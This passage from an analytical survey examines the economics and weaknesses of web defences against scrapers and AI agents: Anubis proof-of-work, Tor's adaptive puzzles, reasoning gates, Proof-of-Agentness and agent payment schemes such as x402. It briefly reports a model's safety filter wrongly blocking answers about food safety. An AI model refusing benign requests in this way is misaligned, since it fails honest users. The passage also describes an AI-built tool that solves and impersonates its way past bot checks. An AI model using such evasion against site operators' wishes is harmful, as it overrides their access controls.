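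GNOME, a free desktop project, found that about 3.2 per cent of requests to its code site solved the Anubis challenge, according to Pinggy. The share of visitors that were bots may differ from the remaining 96.8 per cent, because one bot can fail thousands of times and some people leave before the puzzle finishes. The figure also doesn't measure how well GNOME's servers coped. Phoronix's *GNOME Infrastructure Now Battling Bots & AI Scrapers Using Fastly* reports that GNOME later redirected some of the traffic to GitHub and added Fastly, a commercial service. Anubis alone evidently wasn't enough, and any later improvement could be due to these other measures.

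Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, announced in August 2025 that crawlers had learned to solve the Anubis challenges and were slowing its site badly (reposted by the forum user Pro in *Codeberg*). Codeberg also had a list of blocked networks, but by mistake had not applied it to the pages behind Anubis. The crawling stopped once Codeberg fixed this. Blocking by network address therefore stopped crawlers that could solve the challenges, at least those that kept using the same networks.

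None of these sites compared visitors who faced Anubis with a similar group who didn't. The early drop at kernel.org was abrupt enough to attribute to Anubis with some confidence. However, the site's later figures show only the share of requests that get through, which depends on how often bots that fail the challenge try again.

### How much does a pass cost a scraper?

Critics of Anubis argue that its puzzles are far too cheap to deter anyone. Ormandy measured a free virtual machine at about 2²¹ SHA-256 hashes per second. At that rate, a pass at difficulty 4 takes 2¹⁶/2²¹, or one thirty-second of a second. Anubis had 11,508 stars (the equivalent of bookmarks) on GitHub at the time, and Ormandy took each to represent one protected site. A scraper could earn a pass for all of them in

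11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds,

or six minutes, and the passes would last a week.

Defenders reply that no large scraper works from one address. If a pass is good only for the address that earned it, a scraper spread over 500,000 addresses needs 500,000 passes for each site. That increases the total cost enormously, but the cost for any one site is still small. The table shows the cost in both cases at Ormandy's hash rate and $1 per processor per day. Laurie and Clayton used that price for a PC in 2004, and cloud companies charge roughly the same for a virtual processor now.

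| What the scraper wants | Passes | Cost at difficulty 4 | Cost at difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass at each of 11,508 sites | 11,508 | 0.4 cents | 7 cents |
| Passes for 500,000 addresses at one site | 500,000 | 18 cents | $2.89 |
| Passes for 500,000 addresses at all 11,508 sites | 5.75 billion | $2,081 | $33,300 |

Only the cost in the bottom row might deter a scraper's operator, and few operators would need half a million addresses for every small site. Ormandy's hash rate is also conservative. Zakaria assumes 50 million hashes per second for a solver in ordinary compiled code, about 24 times Ormandy's rate, which would cut the $33,300 to about $1,400.

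Kernel.org's figures give a similar estimate for a real site. Scrapers there get about 1.86 million pages a day. If each address still makes four or five requests, they need about 413,000 passes. At difficulty 5 and Ormandy's rate, each pass takes half a second, so the scrapers spend about $2.40 a day on puzzles. At the same price, the 14 cores building their pages cost the site about $14 a day. Even if the scrapers solved a new puzzle for every page, they would spend only about $10.80 a day.

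The price is low largely because purpose-built solvers are much faster than browsers. According to semiquaver, an iPhone 17 computed about 100,000 hashes per second in its browser and took three minutes to solve FFmpeg's difficulty 6 puzzle. On the same phone, a solver that semiquaver built with an AI coding tool in about ten minutes ran at more than 200 million hashes per second, fast enough to solve the puzzle in less than a tenth of a second. The iPhone's browser may be unusually slow, since other iPhone owners in the discussion reported similar results and a three-year-old laptop needed only eight seconds. Still, the roughly 2,000-fold gap between two programs on one phone is far larger than the factor of four by which Laurie and Clayton reduced their headroom for email to allow for differences between machines.

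A memory-hard puzzle should narrow this gap, but sites still couldn't make it very costly for scrapers, because readers won't wait long for a page. In an exchange that followed a comment by hedora, one participant suggested that puzzles worth 2 cents a page would make copying 100 billion pages cost $2 billion. Another, jsnell, replied that real visitors would tolerate perhaps a ten-thousandth of that, which would cut the total to $200,000. Even that total assumes a new puzzle for every page, whereas an Anubis pass lets a scraper keep fetching pages until the pass expires or the site blocks its address.

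Reusing passes favours heavy visitors, because someone who reads one page does as much work as a scraper that uses one pass for a thousand. In a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek compares proof-of-work with the slow hash functions that protect passwords. An attacker has to hash millions of wrong guesses for each right one, while the legitimate user hashes one password, so the attacker does nearly all the work. A scraper has no wrong guesses to work through, because every pass gets it a page it wants.

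Crote argues that the pass is useful mainly in combination with blocking. A legitimate reader solves the puzzle once and keeps access for thousands of requests. A scraper is detected and blocked after about a dozen requests, and then needs a new address and has to solve a new puzzle. This makes each new identity harder to get and less useful, as a defence against Sybil attacks should. It could work against a scraper with few addresses, but scrapers at kernel.org leave each address after four or five requests, before making the dozen or so needed to detect them.

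### Does the work matter, or just the browser?

A scraper that uses a simple download tool can't pass an Anubis puzzle because the tool doesn't run JavaScript. Requiring JavaScript could therefore stop many scrapers even if the puzzle itself were trivial. One defender of Anubis, tjhorner, makes this point in the discussion *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?*. On this view, Anubis was only ever meant to stop crawlers that don't run a full browser.

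Several other facts support this explanation. At difficulty 4, a pass costs about 0.00004 cents at Ormandy's rate, which is too little to explain why bots abandoned kernel.org overnight. Anubis's developers also offer the self-reloading page, which requires no computation. Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the page visitors see while they wait, describes the puzzle as a placeholder meant to give the developers time to find better ways of recognising automated browsers, for example by how they draw fonts.

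The best evidence that the work itself keeps bots out comes from kernel.org's move from difficulty 4 to difficulty 5. The bots could already solve the puzzle, so a browser requirement alone should no longer have stopped them, yet the change kept them out for months. It added only about half a second of computing per pass, so the expense probably didn't deter them. They may have been running the site's own slow JavaScript and giving up on pages that took too long, in which case the work mattered because it caused a delay. Or they may have been using a solver written for difficulty 4 that nobody had updated, in which case the work hardly mattered.

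A site could separate these explanations by assigning networks at random to different challenges. One group would get a script with no work, another a script that waits two seconds, and others puzzles of difficulty 4 and 5. If the script with no work cut scraping as much as the puzzles did, the browser requirement would be responsible. If the two-second wait did as well as a puzzle of the same length, the delay would be responsible. Only a further reduction from the puzzles would be evidence that the computation itself reduces scraping. The site should assign whole networks rather than single addresses because scrapers change address often. It should also count the pages scrapers obtain rather than the challenges they fail.

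The distinction isn't completely sharp, because running a browser also takes computing resources. One commenter in semiquaver's discussion suggests that many bots use lightweight tools to save resources. Another thinks that memory limits them more than processor time does. If so, forcing a scraper to run a browser also places a burden on it, perhaps a larger one than computing the hashes.

Andy (2025) mentions in *Re: Anubis for Debian Server?* that SourceHut, another code host, tried Anubis and then switched to Go-away, a program that doesn't use JavaScript challenges. Andy didn't know how well Go-away was working.

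If Anubis works mainly because scraper operators haven't bothered to adapt, AI coding tools will weaken it. Zakaria asked a language model to read a discussion on the kernel's mailing-list site, which Anubis protects. The model wrote a tool that solves the puzzle in compiled code, imitates the way Chrome opens connections, and starts a real browser if those methods fail. The agent got in. A site's operator might be happy to admit an honest, unattested agent like this one, but a scraper's operator could get the same tool just as easily.

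It isn't clear whose processors solve the puzzles for the large scraping networks. A contributor to Fedora's forum, in *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, suspects that the puzzles are solved on the computers of people who installed a free browser add-on, so the scraper's operator doesn't care how hard they are. Others, replying to Ryabitsev-Prime, think that household devices only relay the traffic and that central servers do the computing. Using central servers would cost the operator a few dollars a day for a site like kernel.org, while using other people's computers would cost nothing.

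### Tor's puzzle, which gets harder under attack

Most Anubis sites set the same puzzle difficulty whether they are busy or idle. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, uses a puzzle that gets harder as demand rises. The Tor Project introduced it in August 2023 for onion services, which are sites that people can reach only through Tor. An onion service can't see its visitors' IP addresses, so it can't block or limit them one by one.

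The puzzle is normally off. When requests arrive faster than the service can handle them, it publishes a suggested level of effort, and each visitor's Tor program solves a puzzle of at least that difficulty before connecting. The service queues requests and answers those with the most work behind them first. A visitor who doesn't get through can try again with a harder puzzle. The Tor Project expected the easiest puzzles to take 5 to 30 milliseconds, and the work to rise to about a minute in a heavy attack.

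This suits the problem better than requiring a fixed amount of work in one respect, because visitors do no work unless someone is flooding the service. It also has a different purpose from most uses of Anubis. Someone flooding the service has to keep doing more work than ordinary visitors, while a scraper only needs its requests to get through eventually and can slow down until the puzzle switches off.

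But the service calculates the suggested effort from the requests it receives, and it can't tell which of them come from an attacker. *Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) showed that an attacker can therefore raise the difficulty for everyone without noticeably congesting the service. This could make an onion service largely unusable, at a cost to the attacker of a couple of dollars an hour. The paper also found that making the rules for updating the difficulty harder to manipulate in this way leaves the service less able to respond to a real flood. A website that adjusted the difficulty of its puzzles to demand would face the same trade-off, and readers on phones would be the first to give up.

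## Can a puzzle make the language model itself do the costly work?

A puzzle can make an agent's language model do the work if solving it takes reading and reasoning that ordinary software can't easily do. Hash puzzles use up processor time, which large scraping networks have plenty of. An AI agent also needs a language model, which reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. The agent's operator usually pays for every token, either to the company that sells access to the model or by running its own machines. Chips built for hashing can't generate tokens, and hijacked home routers can't generate many. Stolen graphics cards are a partial substitute for paid access, because they can run a model that anyone may download.

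Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, propose making agents use up tokens on a *reasoning gate*, a set of word puzzles that an agent must solve before the site serves it. They decided against hash puzzles because attackers with graphics cards or botnets can solve them easily, and because some agents handle only text and cannot run a hashing program. They also ruled out CAPTCHAs, the tests with distorted letters or street signs that are meant to be easy for people and hard for software, because current models can solve those too.

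### How reasoning gates work

Kumar and colleagues set four criteria for a puzzle and found that existing kinds each failed at least one of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | A puzzle that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Computational asymmetry | Cheap to make and check, expensive to solve | Programming tasks, because the site has to run the submitted code to check it |
| Scalability | Billions of different puzzles at a low running cost | Advanced science problems, which experts have to write |
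| Robustness | No shortcuts through web search, solver programs or cheap labour, and no new way to attack the server | Logic puzzles, which existing solver programs can handle |
| Compatibility | Adjustable difficulty, and text that small models can read | CAPTCHAs, which need images |

Their own puzzle hides an English word behind a list of clues, one for each letter. In one easy example, the clues are the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (*Iliad*), the layering of social classes (stratification), the simplest straight figure in geometry (line), the research method in which anthropologists immerse themselves in a community (ethnography) and the study of human society (sociology). The first letters of the answers spell "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues from more varied subjects.

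A clue can have several reasonable answers, so a model may have to use extra tokens to check and revise its first attempt. In a sample solution in the paper, the answer to a clue about fluid collecting in body tissues is "edema", which makes the hidden word "PECKAGE". A model would have to notice that "PECKAGE" isn't a word and find a term beginning with A for the condition.

A site makes the puzzles in advance. A generator model writes candidates, and three OpenAI models of different strength (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o3) try to solve them. A puzzle goes into the "hard" set, for example, only if the strongest model can solve it and the others can't. The generator then uses these puzzles as examples to write many more from randomly chosen words and subjects, and another model checks that each has a solution. The choice of generator matters, because 46% of the puzzles GPT-4o wrote had no solution,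 compared with 4% for o3-mini and none for o3.

When an agent arrives, the site picks puzzles from this stock and compares the agent's answers with the stored ones. It can require the agent to solve all the chosen puzzles or only a certain number of them.

### What a gate costs the agent and the site

On the hardest puzzles, o3-mini used about 5,000 tokens to generate a gate. DeepSeek R1 used the most tokens to solve one, at 46,000, or 9.2 times as many. On average, solving took 6.4 times as many tokens as generating for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and 5.2 times as many for other models. R1's 46,000 tokens would have cost about 10 cents at the price listed in an old edition of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, $2.19 per million output tokens. That is more than 4,000 times the cost of a two-second hash puzzle.

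However, nine to one is a very low ratio for a puzzle of this kind. For a 20-bit Hashcash stamp, the ratio is about a million to one. A hostile visitor to a site with reasoning gates could use up the puzzles the site paid to make by requesting and abandoning them. The site could reuse puzzles, but a scraper could then save the answers. If it met every puzzle ten times and solved it once, it would do a tenth of the intended work.

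Kumar and colleagues also tested gates on a website and on a tool server, which offers functions that agents can call without a browser. Agents passed on every attempt. On the website, an agent using o3-mini took 2 minutes 35 seconds on average, and one using o3 took 4 minutes 50 seconds. On the tool server, the o3-mini agent took 30 seconds and the o3 agent took 17. Ten volunteers without AI help took about 11 minutes. They passed in two of ten attempts without the internet and six of ten with it.

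If the gates on the website and the tool server were similar, most of the agents' delay on the website came from operating the browser. A scraper could avoid that delay by copying the puzzle's text and sending it straight to the model. It could also send thousands of puzzles at once, because the model's provider supplies the machines. The delay would therefore do little to limit a large scraper, so the gate would have to deter it through the cost of tokens.

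Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these trials, and there doesn't seem to be a published repeat with current models. Token prices have also fallen a lot. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, which announced a small model in October 2025, lists $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, while *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists $0.10 and $0.50 for a later version. At the later price, 46,000 output tokens cost 2.3 cents and the 5,000 used to make the gate cost 0.25 cents. If both sides use the cheaper model, the ratio of their costs stays the same, but the gate deters less because getting through it costs less.

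Stronger models would also reduce the ratio if they needed fewer tokens to find the word, but the trials give only mixed evidence that they do. On easy puzzles, o3 used 4,430 tokens and o3-mini used 6,250, but on medium puzzles o3 used slightly more than o3-mini.

An attacker can also choose a model that doesn't write out long working. GPT-4o solved 75 per cent of the easy puzzles, using about 480 tokens on each puzzle, or 640 per correct answer. o3-mini solved 84 per cent but used about 7,400 tokens per correct answer. GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none of the hard puzzles, and o3 solved only 30 per cent. These percentages aren't independent evidence of difficulty, because the same three models had helped to select the puzzles. Still, a site seems to have to choose between puzzles that a cheap model can solve with few tokens and puzzles that shut out many honest agents.

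Puzzles that make a model use many tokens may also be hardest on people who can't afford the best models. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) tested models on a different kind of puzzle and found that three open-source reasoning models averaged 57,784 tokens per puzzle, twice the average for the rest. Some of the three were among the worst performers.

### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, want a test that lets agents in and keeps simple scripts out. It is meant for services that welcome agents, such as tool servers, where a script can submit junk using almost no resources. The junk occupies the server and wastes the tokens of any agent that reads it. The test should require as little work as possible from an honest agent, whereas a reasoning gate is supposed to require a lot of work from every agent.

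The service starts with a private library of 40 report templates, 291 questions, and 208 names of things such as enzymes and drugs. The templates and questions have gaps for names and values, which the service fills at random for each visitor. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer directly from the chosen values, without reading the report. The visitor receives only the finished report and the question, and has to return a short answer.

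In one example, a 624-word laboratory report describes six enzymes, drugs and receptors. The question is which of two receptors has the higher IC50, the concentration of a substance needed to halve an activity. The values are 0.14 and 8.35, but they appear in a paragraph with several other measurements. An early statement that the receptors behave alike is also wrong.

Xu and Li gave the same 100 challenges to eight language models. The models answered 772 of the 800 correctly, or 96.5 per cent, and their median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The weakest model scored 85 per cent and two scored 100. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because its safety filter blocked its answers to questions about food safety, so an honest agent could fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Two simple scripts scored 21 and 4 per cent.

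The models used 1,647 tokens per challenge on average, about 1,500 of them to read the report and question. At Haiku 5.5's prices, each challenge costs about 0.02 cents. A scraper that had to pass a new challenge for each of PatronView's 1.5 million pages would spend about $330, compared with $35 for two-second hash puzzles and $3,000 for a fee of 0.2 cents per page.

Making and checking a challenge took a third of a millisecond of computing. At $1 per processor per day, the agent pays more than 50,000 times as much as the service, not counting the cost of preparing the library. Proof-of-Agentness gets a far better ratio than nine to one by filling in templates instead of having a model write each puzzle, but templates are also easier to learn.

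### Passing without the work

The better of Xu and Li's two scripts scored 21 per cent and took three milliseconds per challenge, so if it could retry, it would need fewer than five attempts on average to pass. If the service required three correct answers in a row, the script would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time and a typical model about 90 per cent. But the script could make a hundred such attempts with about a second of computing. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple scripts can answer. The service could also limit failed attempts per visitor, but a Sybil attack would get around that.

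The library also has to stay secret, because anyone who knows the templates can write fixed rules for answering the questions. Xu and Li warn that an observer could reconstruct the templates from enough challenges, and they advise replacing the library periodically. If the service were equally likely to pick any of its 291 questions, a scraper would see all of them after about 1,800 challenges on average. Answering that many with Haiku 5.5 would cost about 40 cents. A coding model could then probably write the rules, much as one wrote a solver for Anubis, and the scraper would no longer need a model to pass.

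Kumar and colleagues' word puzzles don't have fixed templates, and attempts to train models to solve them have had little success so far. Showing models many solved examples raised their scores by three to five percentage points. Further training on the puzzles raised three models' scores by one to five points and lowered GPT-4o's from 37 to 34 per cent. This training didn't noticeably change the number of tokens the models used.

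These attempts all used general language models, but a specialised solver might work differently. If a small search program could narrow each clue to three possible first letters, an 11-letter word would have 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible spellings. A computer could check them all against a dictionary in well under a second, and usually only one would be a real word. Nobody seems to have tried this on reasoning gates, but the rule that helps a reasoning model notice the error in "PECKAGE" would also help such a program.

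### People and dishonest agents

Reasoning gates would shut out many human readers, who are unlikely to spend 11 minutes on word puzzles. Kumar and colleagues would let people without agents bypass the gate by logging in or using attestation. Their scheme therefore lets agents stay unidentified if they solve the puzzle, but requires people to identify themselves. On the recipe site, a reader who only wanted to look at a page would have to sign in first.

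Someone could complete a Proof-of-Agentness challenge by hand, but reading 820 words would take about three and a half minutes. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that excludes people on purpose. It has three rounds, each with a technical report to read and a question to answer within 15 seconds. The coding agent Claude Code passed 18 of 20 sessions, with a median of 7.1 seconds per round. Xu and colleagues calculate from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round, but they didn't test any people. They acknowledge that the time limit could also exclude honest agents that use smaller models or slower connections. A test like this could suit a separate entrance for agents, but not a page that people also visit.

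None of these tests measures whether an agent is honest. A fraudster's agent can read a laboratory report as well as a student's research assistant can, and someone running an agent on a stolen model account doesn't pay for the tokens. Xu and Li point out that a scraper can use a model to pass once and then send its remaining requests with a script, much as it can reuse an Anubis pass. More frequent challenges would prevent this, but they would also cost the operators of honest agents more.

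Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, provides some evidence. To post there, an agent must read a garbled word problem, find two numbers and an operation, and submit the result within five minutes, according to the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Ten failures lead to suspension. *Form Without Function* (2026) dates this check to 25 February and compares the weeks before and after. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent.

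The puzzle clearly didn't stop agents from submitting spam, but the comparison can't show whether it reduced the amount. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents the same day, which may have increased posting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) dates the check to early February, and 60.3 per cent of posts in the week before 25 February already had "verified" status. Two-thirds of posts in the following week were still waiting for verification, so readers may never have seen much of the spam.

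*CAPTA* (2026) describes a way to identify the language model behind an agent from its answers to a few challenges. A site could use this to give stronger models harder puzzles. But thousands of unrelated operators may use the same model, so identifying it does little to establish who is responsible for the agent.

Honest agents also have to use tokens on text that nobody needs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that gates increase energy use for both agents and sites, and suggest looking for puzzles whose solutions would be useful elsewhere. They say that making the puzzles is still too expensive for small sites, and expect large companies to supply them as a service. If 100,000 visitors a day each used 46,000 tokens on a gate, together they would pay about $2,300 a day at Haiku 5.5's prices, and the site would pay another $250 to generate the puzzles. If the site instead charged each visitor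 a cash fee of 2.3 cents, the visitors would pay the same amount, but the site would receive it.

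## How do payment schemes charge an agent, and which of them still need identity?

A site that charges money instead of computation has to tell the agent a price, collect the money and match the payment to the request. Online shops do this with accounts and card numbers, but card fees are too high for very small sums. In *Bajillion*, a paper on settling tiny payments, O'Grady and Policharla (2026) put these fees at around 3 per cent plus 30 cents per transaction. A recipe site that sold a page for one cent by card would lose about 29 cents on the sale.

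Payment schemes for agents avoid this in two main ways. Cloudflare's pay per crawl adds each crawler's small charges to a running bill and collects them together, so it has to know which crawler to bill for each request. With x402, the agent attaches a payment to the request, and the seller doesn't need to know who is paying.

### Pay per crawl

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) announced a private beta on 1 July 2025. Requests reach Cloudflare's network before they reach the site, so Cloudflare can charge the crawlers. The site's owner sets one price for the whole site and chooses whether to admit, charge or block each crawler. According to Godberry Studios, owners have also been able to make some pages free since December 2025, and the minimum price is one cent per page.

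A crawler's operator has some work to do before it can buy anything. It must publish a Web Bot Auth key and register the key's web address and the crawler's User-Agent string with Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, the guide for operators, also has them open a Cloudflare account and connect it to Stripe, a payments company. If the recipe site charges one cent, a purchase then goes like this:

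1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request with Web Bot Auth.
2. Cloudflare replies with a 402 and a *crawler-price* header of USD 0.01.
3. The crawler signs and sends the request again, adding a *crawler-exact-price* header of USD 0.01 to show that it agrees.
4. Cloudflare returns the page with a *crawler-charged* header and records the charge.

A crawler can skip the first exchange by stating the most it will pay in a *crawler-max-price* header. If it offers five cents for a one-cent page, it pays one cent. If the page costs more than the offer, Cloudflare replies with a 402 and the price.

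Cloudflare adds up the charges and bills the operator's card or bank account at the end of each day, not during each request, according to Allen, Whiteside and colleagues in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. Cloudflare's *Manage payouts* describes monthly payments to site owners through Stripe, with a minimum payout. Owners have to ask Cloudflare for their current balance because the dashboard doesn't show it. Crawlers aren't charged for failed requests but, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, they pay twice if they fetch the same page twice.

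The signature protects the operator's account. Without it, anyone could copy a well-known crawler's User-Agent string and read pages at that company's expense. But it also prevents unattested agents from paying. The student with a home-made research assistant might be willing to pay a cent for a recipe, but the assistant would have to register first. A site owner can still select "charge" for a crawler that has no account, but Cloudflare describes the result as functionally equivalent to blocking it. The crawler gets a 402 instead of a 403, from which its operator can at least infer that an account would help. Cloudflare applies the site's bot-blocking rules first, so a crawler blocked by those rules never receives a price.

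Cloudflare is now experimenting with a version that depends even more on knowing who the buyer is. Pay Per Use pays a publisher when its content appears in an AI system's answer, because the number of pages a crawler fetches is a poor measure of their value. The payments depend on the uses that buyers report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*), and a publisher would have little reason to trust a usage report from an operator it couldn't identify.

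Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal would let a site charge agents itself, without Cloudflare. Owners can set prices by section of the site and by purpose. The sample file, for example, gives search crawlers free access to articles and charges agents one cent for a premium page. To pay, an agent gets a voucher in advance from a settlement service and sends it with a signed request. The voucher works only for that agent's operator, so a thief can't spend it. A prototype added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. If a visitor doesn't sign, the owner can either serve the page free or refuse it and ask for a signature. Unsigned visitors have no way to pay, so payment under terms.txt also requires identity.

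### x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, designed x402 so that a buyer would not need an account with the seller. The agent pays from a *wallet*, which consists of a pair of cryptographic keys and an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever holds the private key can spend the money at that address. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin worth one US dollar. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the exchange, which for the same one-cent recipe would be:

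1. The agent requests the page, without identifying itself.
2. The server replies with a 402 and a *PAYMENT-REQUIRED* header containing the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's wallet address.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to that address, and sends the request again with the authorisation in a *PAYMENT-SIGNATURE* header.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks it and submits it to the blockchain.
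5. The server returns the page, with a *PAYMENT-RESPONSE* header confirming that the payment went through.

The *Exact Scheme* part of the x402 specification lists what the facilitator must check. The signature must be valid, the wallet must hold enough money, and the authorised amount must cover the price. The authorisation also has a start time, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a number the agent uses only once, so a seller can't cash the same authorisation twice. Finally, the facilitator simulates the transfer to check that it would succeed. The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't take more or send the payment elsewhere because the agent has signed the amount and the recipient. A server could do all this itself, but it would need its own connection to the blockchain.

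Cloudflare's Lohe, Ridgely and Papper write in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that with x402 "the payment itself is the credential". An x402 signature proves only that the sender controls some money, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature ties a request to a published key. Anyone can create a new wallet for free, so the seller learns little about who is paying, although it can recognise a returning wallet. The seller also can't tell from the payment itself whether the payer is a fraudster.

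Identity can still matter when the payment protocol doesn't require it. Coinbase's widely used facilitator screens each payment and declines any that involве a sanctioned or high-risk address. Sellers may also need to know where a buyer is for tax purposes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* quotes a developer who asks whom to invoice for a stablecoin payment from a stranger, and what rate of value added tax to apply. European rules can make the tax depend on the buyer's country, which a wallet address doesn't reveal. A European company might therefore have to ask anonymous customers where they are and judge whether their answers are reliable.

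### Charging strangers through Amazon and Cloudflare

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), launched an x402 scheme on 15 June for sites that use CloudFront, its network for delivering web pages. The scheme is part of the firewall that Amazon sells with CloudFront, which detects more than 650 types of AI bot and sorts them into two groups. "Verified" agents have a Web Bot Auth signature or come from an IP range that their operator has documented. The firewall detects "unverified" agents from their User-Agent string, behaviour and address reputation. The site owner can charge either group, admit it free, block it, count its requests, or check it with a CAPTCHA or a silent browser test. Payments go straight to the owner's wallet, and AWS takes no share.

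An owner could therefore let verified agents in free and charge unverified ones a cent, which pay per crawl can't do. But the firewall charges only agents that it recognises as AI bots. The scrapers at kernel.org looked like ordinary browsers, and a scraper that fooled Amazon's firewall in the same way wouldn't be charged. A site can charge an agent without knowing who it belongs to, but if people read the page free, the site still has to detect that the visitor is an agent.

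The order of events protects both sides to some extent. AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works* describes a firewall that checks the authorisation, fetches the page from the site, settles the payment and only then sends the page. The agent therefore pays nothing if the site returns an error, and gets no page if the payment fails. An agent that loses its connection can retry for up to 15 minutes without paying again, provided it attached an identifier to the payment. The agent still pays full price for a page that loads but contains nothing useful.

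Cloudflare announced its own x402 product, the Monetization Gateway, about two weeks after Amazon's launch. It is meant to let site owners sell access to anything behind Cloudflare, including pages, datasets and tools that agents can call. One planned rule applies only to callers without an account. When they request something that requires a login, a server normally replies with a 401, "Unauthorized". The gateway would instead reply with a 402 and a price, so they could pay for access. Existing customers would log in as before.

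Of these schemes, this one comes closest to making payment a substitute for identity, but it helps only where the site already refuses unidentified visitors. The recipe page is open to everyone, so the server never sends a 401 and the rule never applies. A commenter quoted by InfoQ makes a similar objection to x402 in general, saying that if a site can't tell bots from people, a bot has no reason to pay for what it can read at the public address. The rule suits a database or a paid tool much better than a free website whose owner wants to charge only bots.

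Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the gateway entered a closed beta on 30 September for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, and that Cloudflare plans to make it widely available by early 2027. For now, buyers have to qualify before they can pay, although x402 doesn't require this. The early sellers in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) include the financial social network Stocktwits, and they charge for model tokens, data interfaces and tools. Sellers will also be able to require a Web Bot Auth signature as well as payment, and Lohe and colleagues expect that many resources will eventually require both.

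Stripe and Tempo, which runs a payments blockchain, have a rival to x402 called the Machine Payments Protocol. O'Grady and Policharla describe both as standards for how an agent learns a price, authorises a payment and presents it to the seller. Both protocols leave the movement of money to another system, so whether the seller learns the payer's name depends on that system. AWS said at its launch that it would soon support the Machine Payments Protocol and payments into Stripe accounts.

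### Settling a one-cent payment

Stablecoins are far cheaper to send than card payments, but their fees still matter at these prices. Coinbase gives each seller 1,000 transactions a month free and then charges 0.1 cents for each one it puts on the blockchain. The blockchain's own fee, known as *gas*, comes on top. If a payment system charges a percentage *r* plus a flat fee *f*, and the seller combines *n* payments of price *p* into one transaction, fees take a share of

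*r* + *f*/(*np*).

For a single one-cent payment through Coinbase, *r* is zero, *f* is 0.1 cents and the share is 10 per cent before gas. At 0.2 cents a page, the share is 50 per cent. To keep fees to a tenth of the price, a seller would have to charge at least one cent through Coinbase or $4.29 by card.

Even an expensive payment system becomes cheap when it combines many small payments into one. At 0.2 cents a page, Amazon's crawler would owe PatronView $234 a day for its 117,000 pages. If Coinbase settled every page separately, its fees would be about $117. If Amazon paid for the whole day in a single card transaction, the fee would be $7.32, or 3 per cent.

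Separate payments also take time. According to O'Grady and Policharla, a blockchain takes hundreds of milliseconds to confirm a payment. This hardly matters for a single page, but at half a second per payment, an agent comparing 300 recipes one after another would spend two and a half minutes waiting. The total number of payments could also be a problem. Cloudflare serves over 81 million requests per second on average, while the fastest recent blockchain protocols order about a million transactions per second. If each request needed its own payment, such a blockchain could cover only about 1.2 per cent of Cloudflare's requests, even if it handled no other transactions.

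Allen and colleagues proposed adding deferred payments to x402. The agent would use its Web Bot Auth key to sign a promise to pay, and the server would return the page immediately. The seller could then collect the total at the end of the day by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The request wouldn't involve a blockchain, and the delay would leave time to dispute a charge. But the seller would be giving credit, so this version of x402 would need to identify the agent, as pay per crawl does, to know who owed the money. Even then, a scraper with a newly registered domain could sign promises all day and then abandon the domain.

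### Bajillion: combining payments without giving credit

O'Grady and Policharla's protocol combines payments while letting the buyer remain a stranger, by having the agent deposit money in advance. Suppose an agent has a dollar in the system and wants to read ten pages at 0.1 cents each. For the first page, it signs a statement that it has paid the site a total of 0.1 cents. An *operator*, the company that runs the service, checks that the agent has enough money and adds its own signature. The agent sends this receipt to the site and gets the page. For the next page, the agent signs a new total of 0.2 cents, and so on up to one cent.

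At the end of each accounting period, called an *epoch*, the operator sends the final totals to a group of computers, the validators, which check the signatures and post everyone's new balance to the blockchain. Because each statement is a running total, the last one replaces all the others. If 1,000 agents each read 100 pages on the recipe site, the validators check 1,000 totals instead of 100,000 payments, and the site's balance on the blockchain changes once.

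The site has to serve each page before the money reaches the blockchain, so a dishonest operator could cause it a loss. O'Grady and Policharla prove that, if most of the validators are honest, the operator can't take more than an agent has signed for or send the money to someone else. The operator can still omit a payment. The site can then prove the omission with its receipt, which halts the whole system and lets everyone withdraw their last posted balance. The site doesn't recover the missing payment, so it should accept receipts only up to an amount it can afford to lose, then wait for those payments to settle on the blockchain before delivering more. The risk is small for pages priced at 0.1 cents.

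Agents don't have to watch for any of this, which is useful because many exist only long enough to finish one task. Earlier systems, such as payment channels, suit them less well. In a *payment channel*, two parties lock up money on a blockchain and exchange signed balances privately, so an agent that visits 50 sites has to open and fund 50 channels. In Bajillion, one deposit can pay any seller that has joined.

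The deposit is an ordinary blockchain transaction, so an agent that buys a single page saves nothing. The agent also can't normally spend a new deposit until the operator next closes the books. The operator can refuse to process anyone's payments, and it sees who is paying whom. Even so, the design lets a seller combine payments from strangers, because they have already deposited the money. Pay per crawl and deferred settlement tie combining payments to giving credit, which requires the seller to know the buyer.

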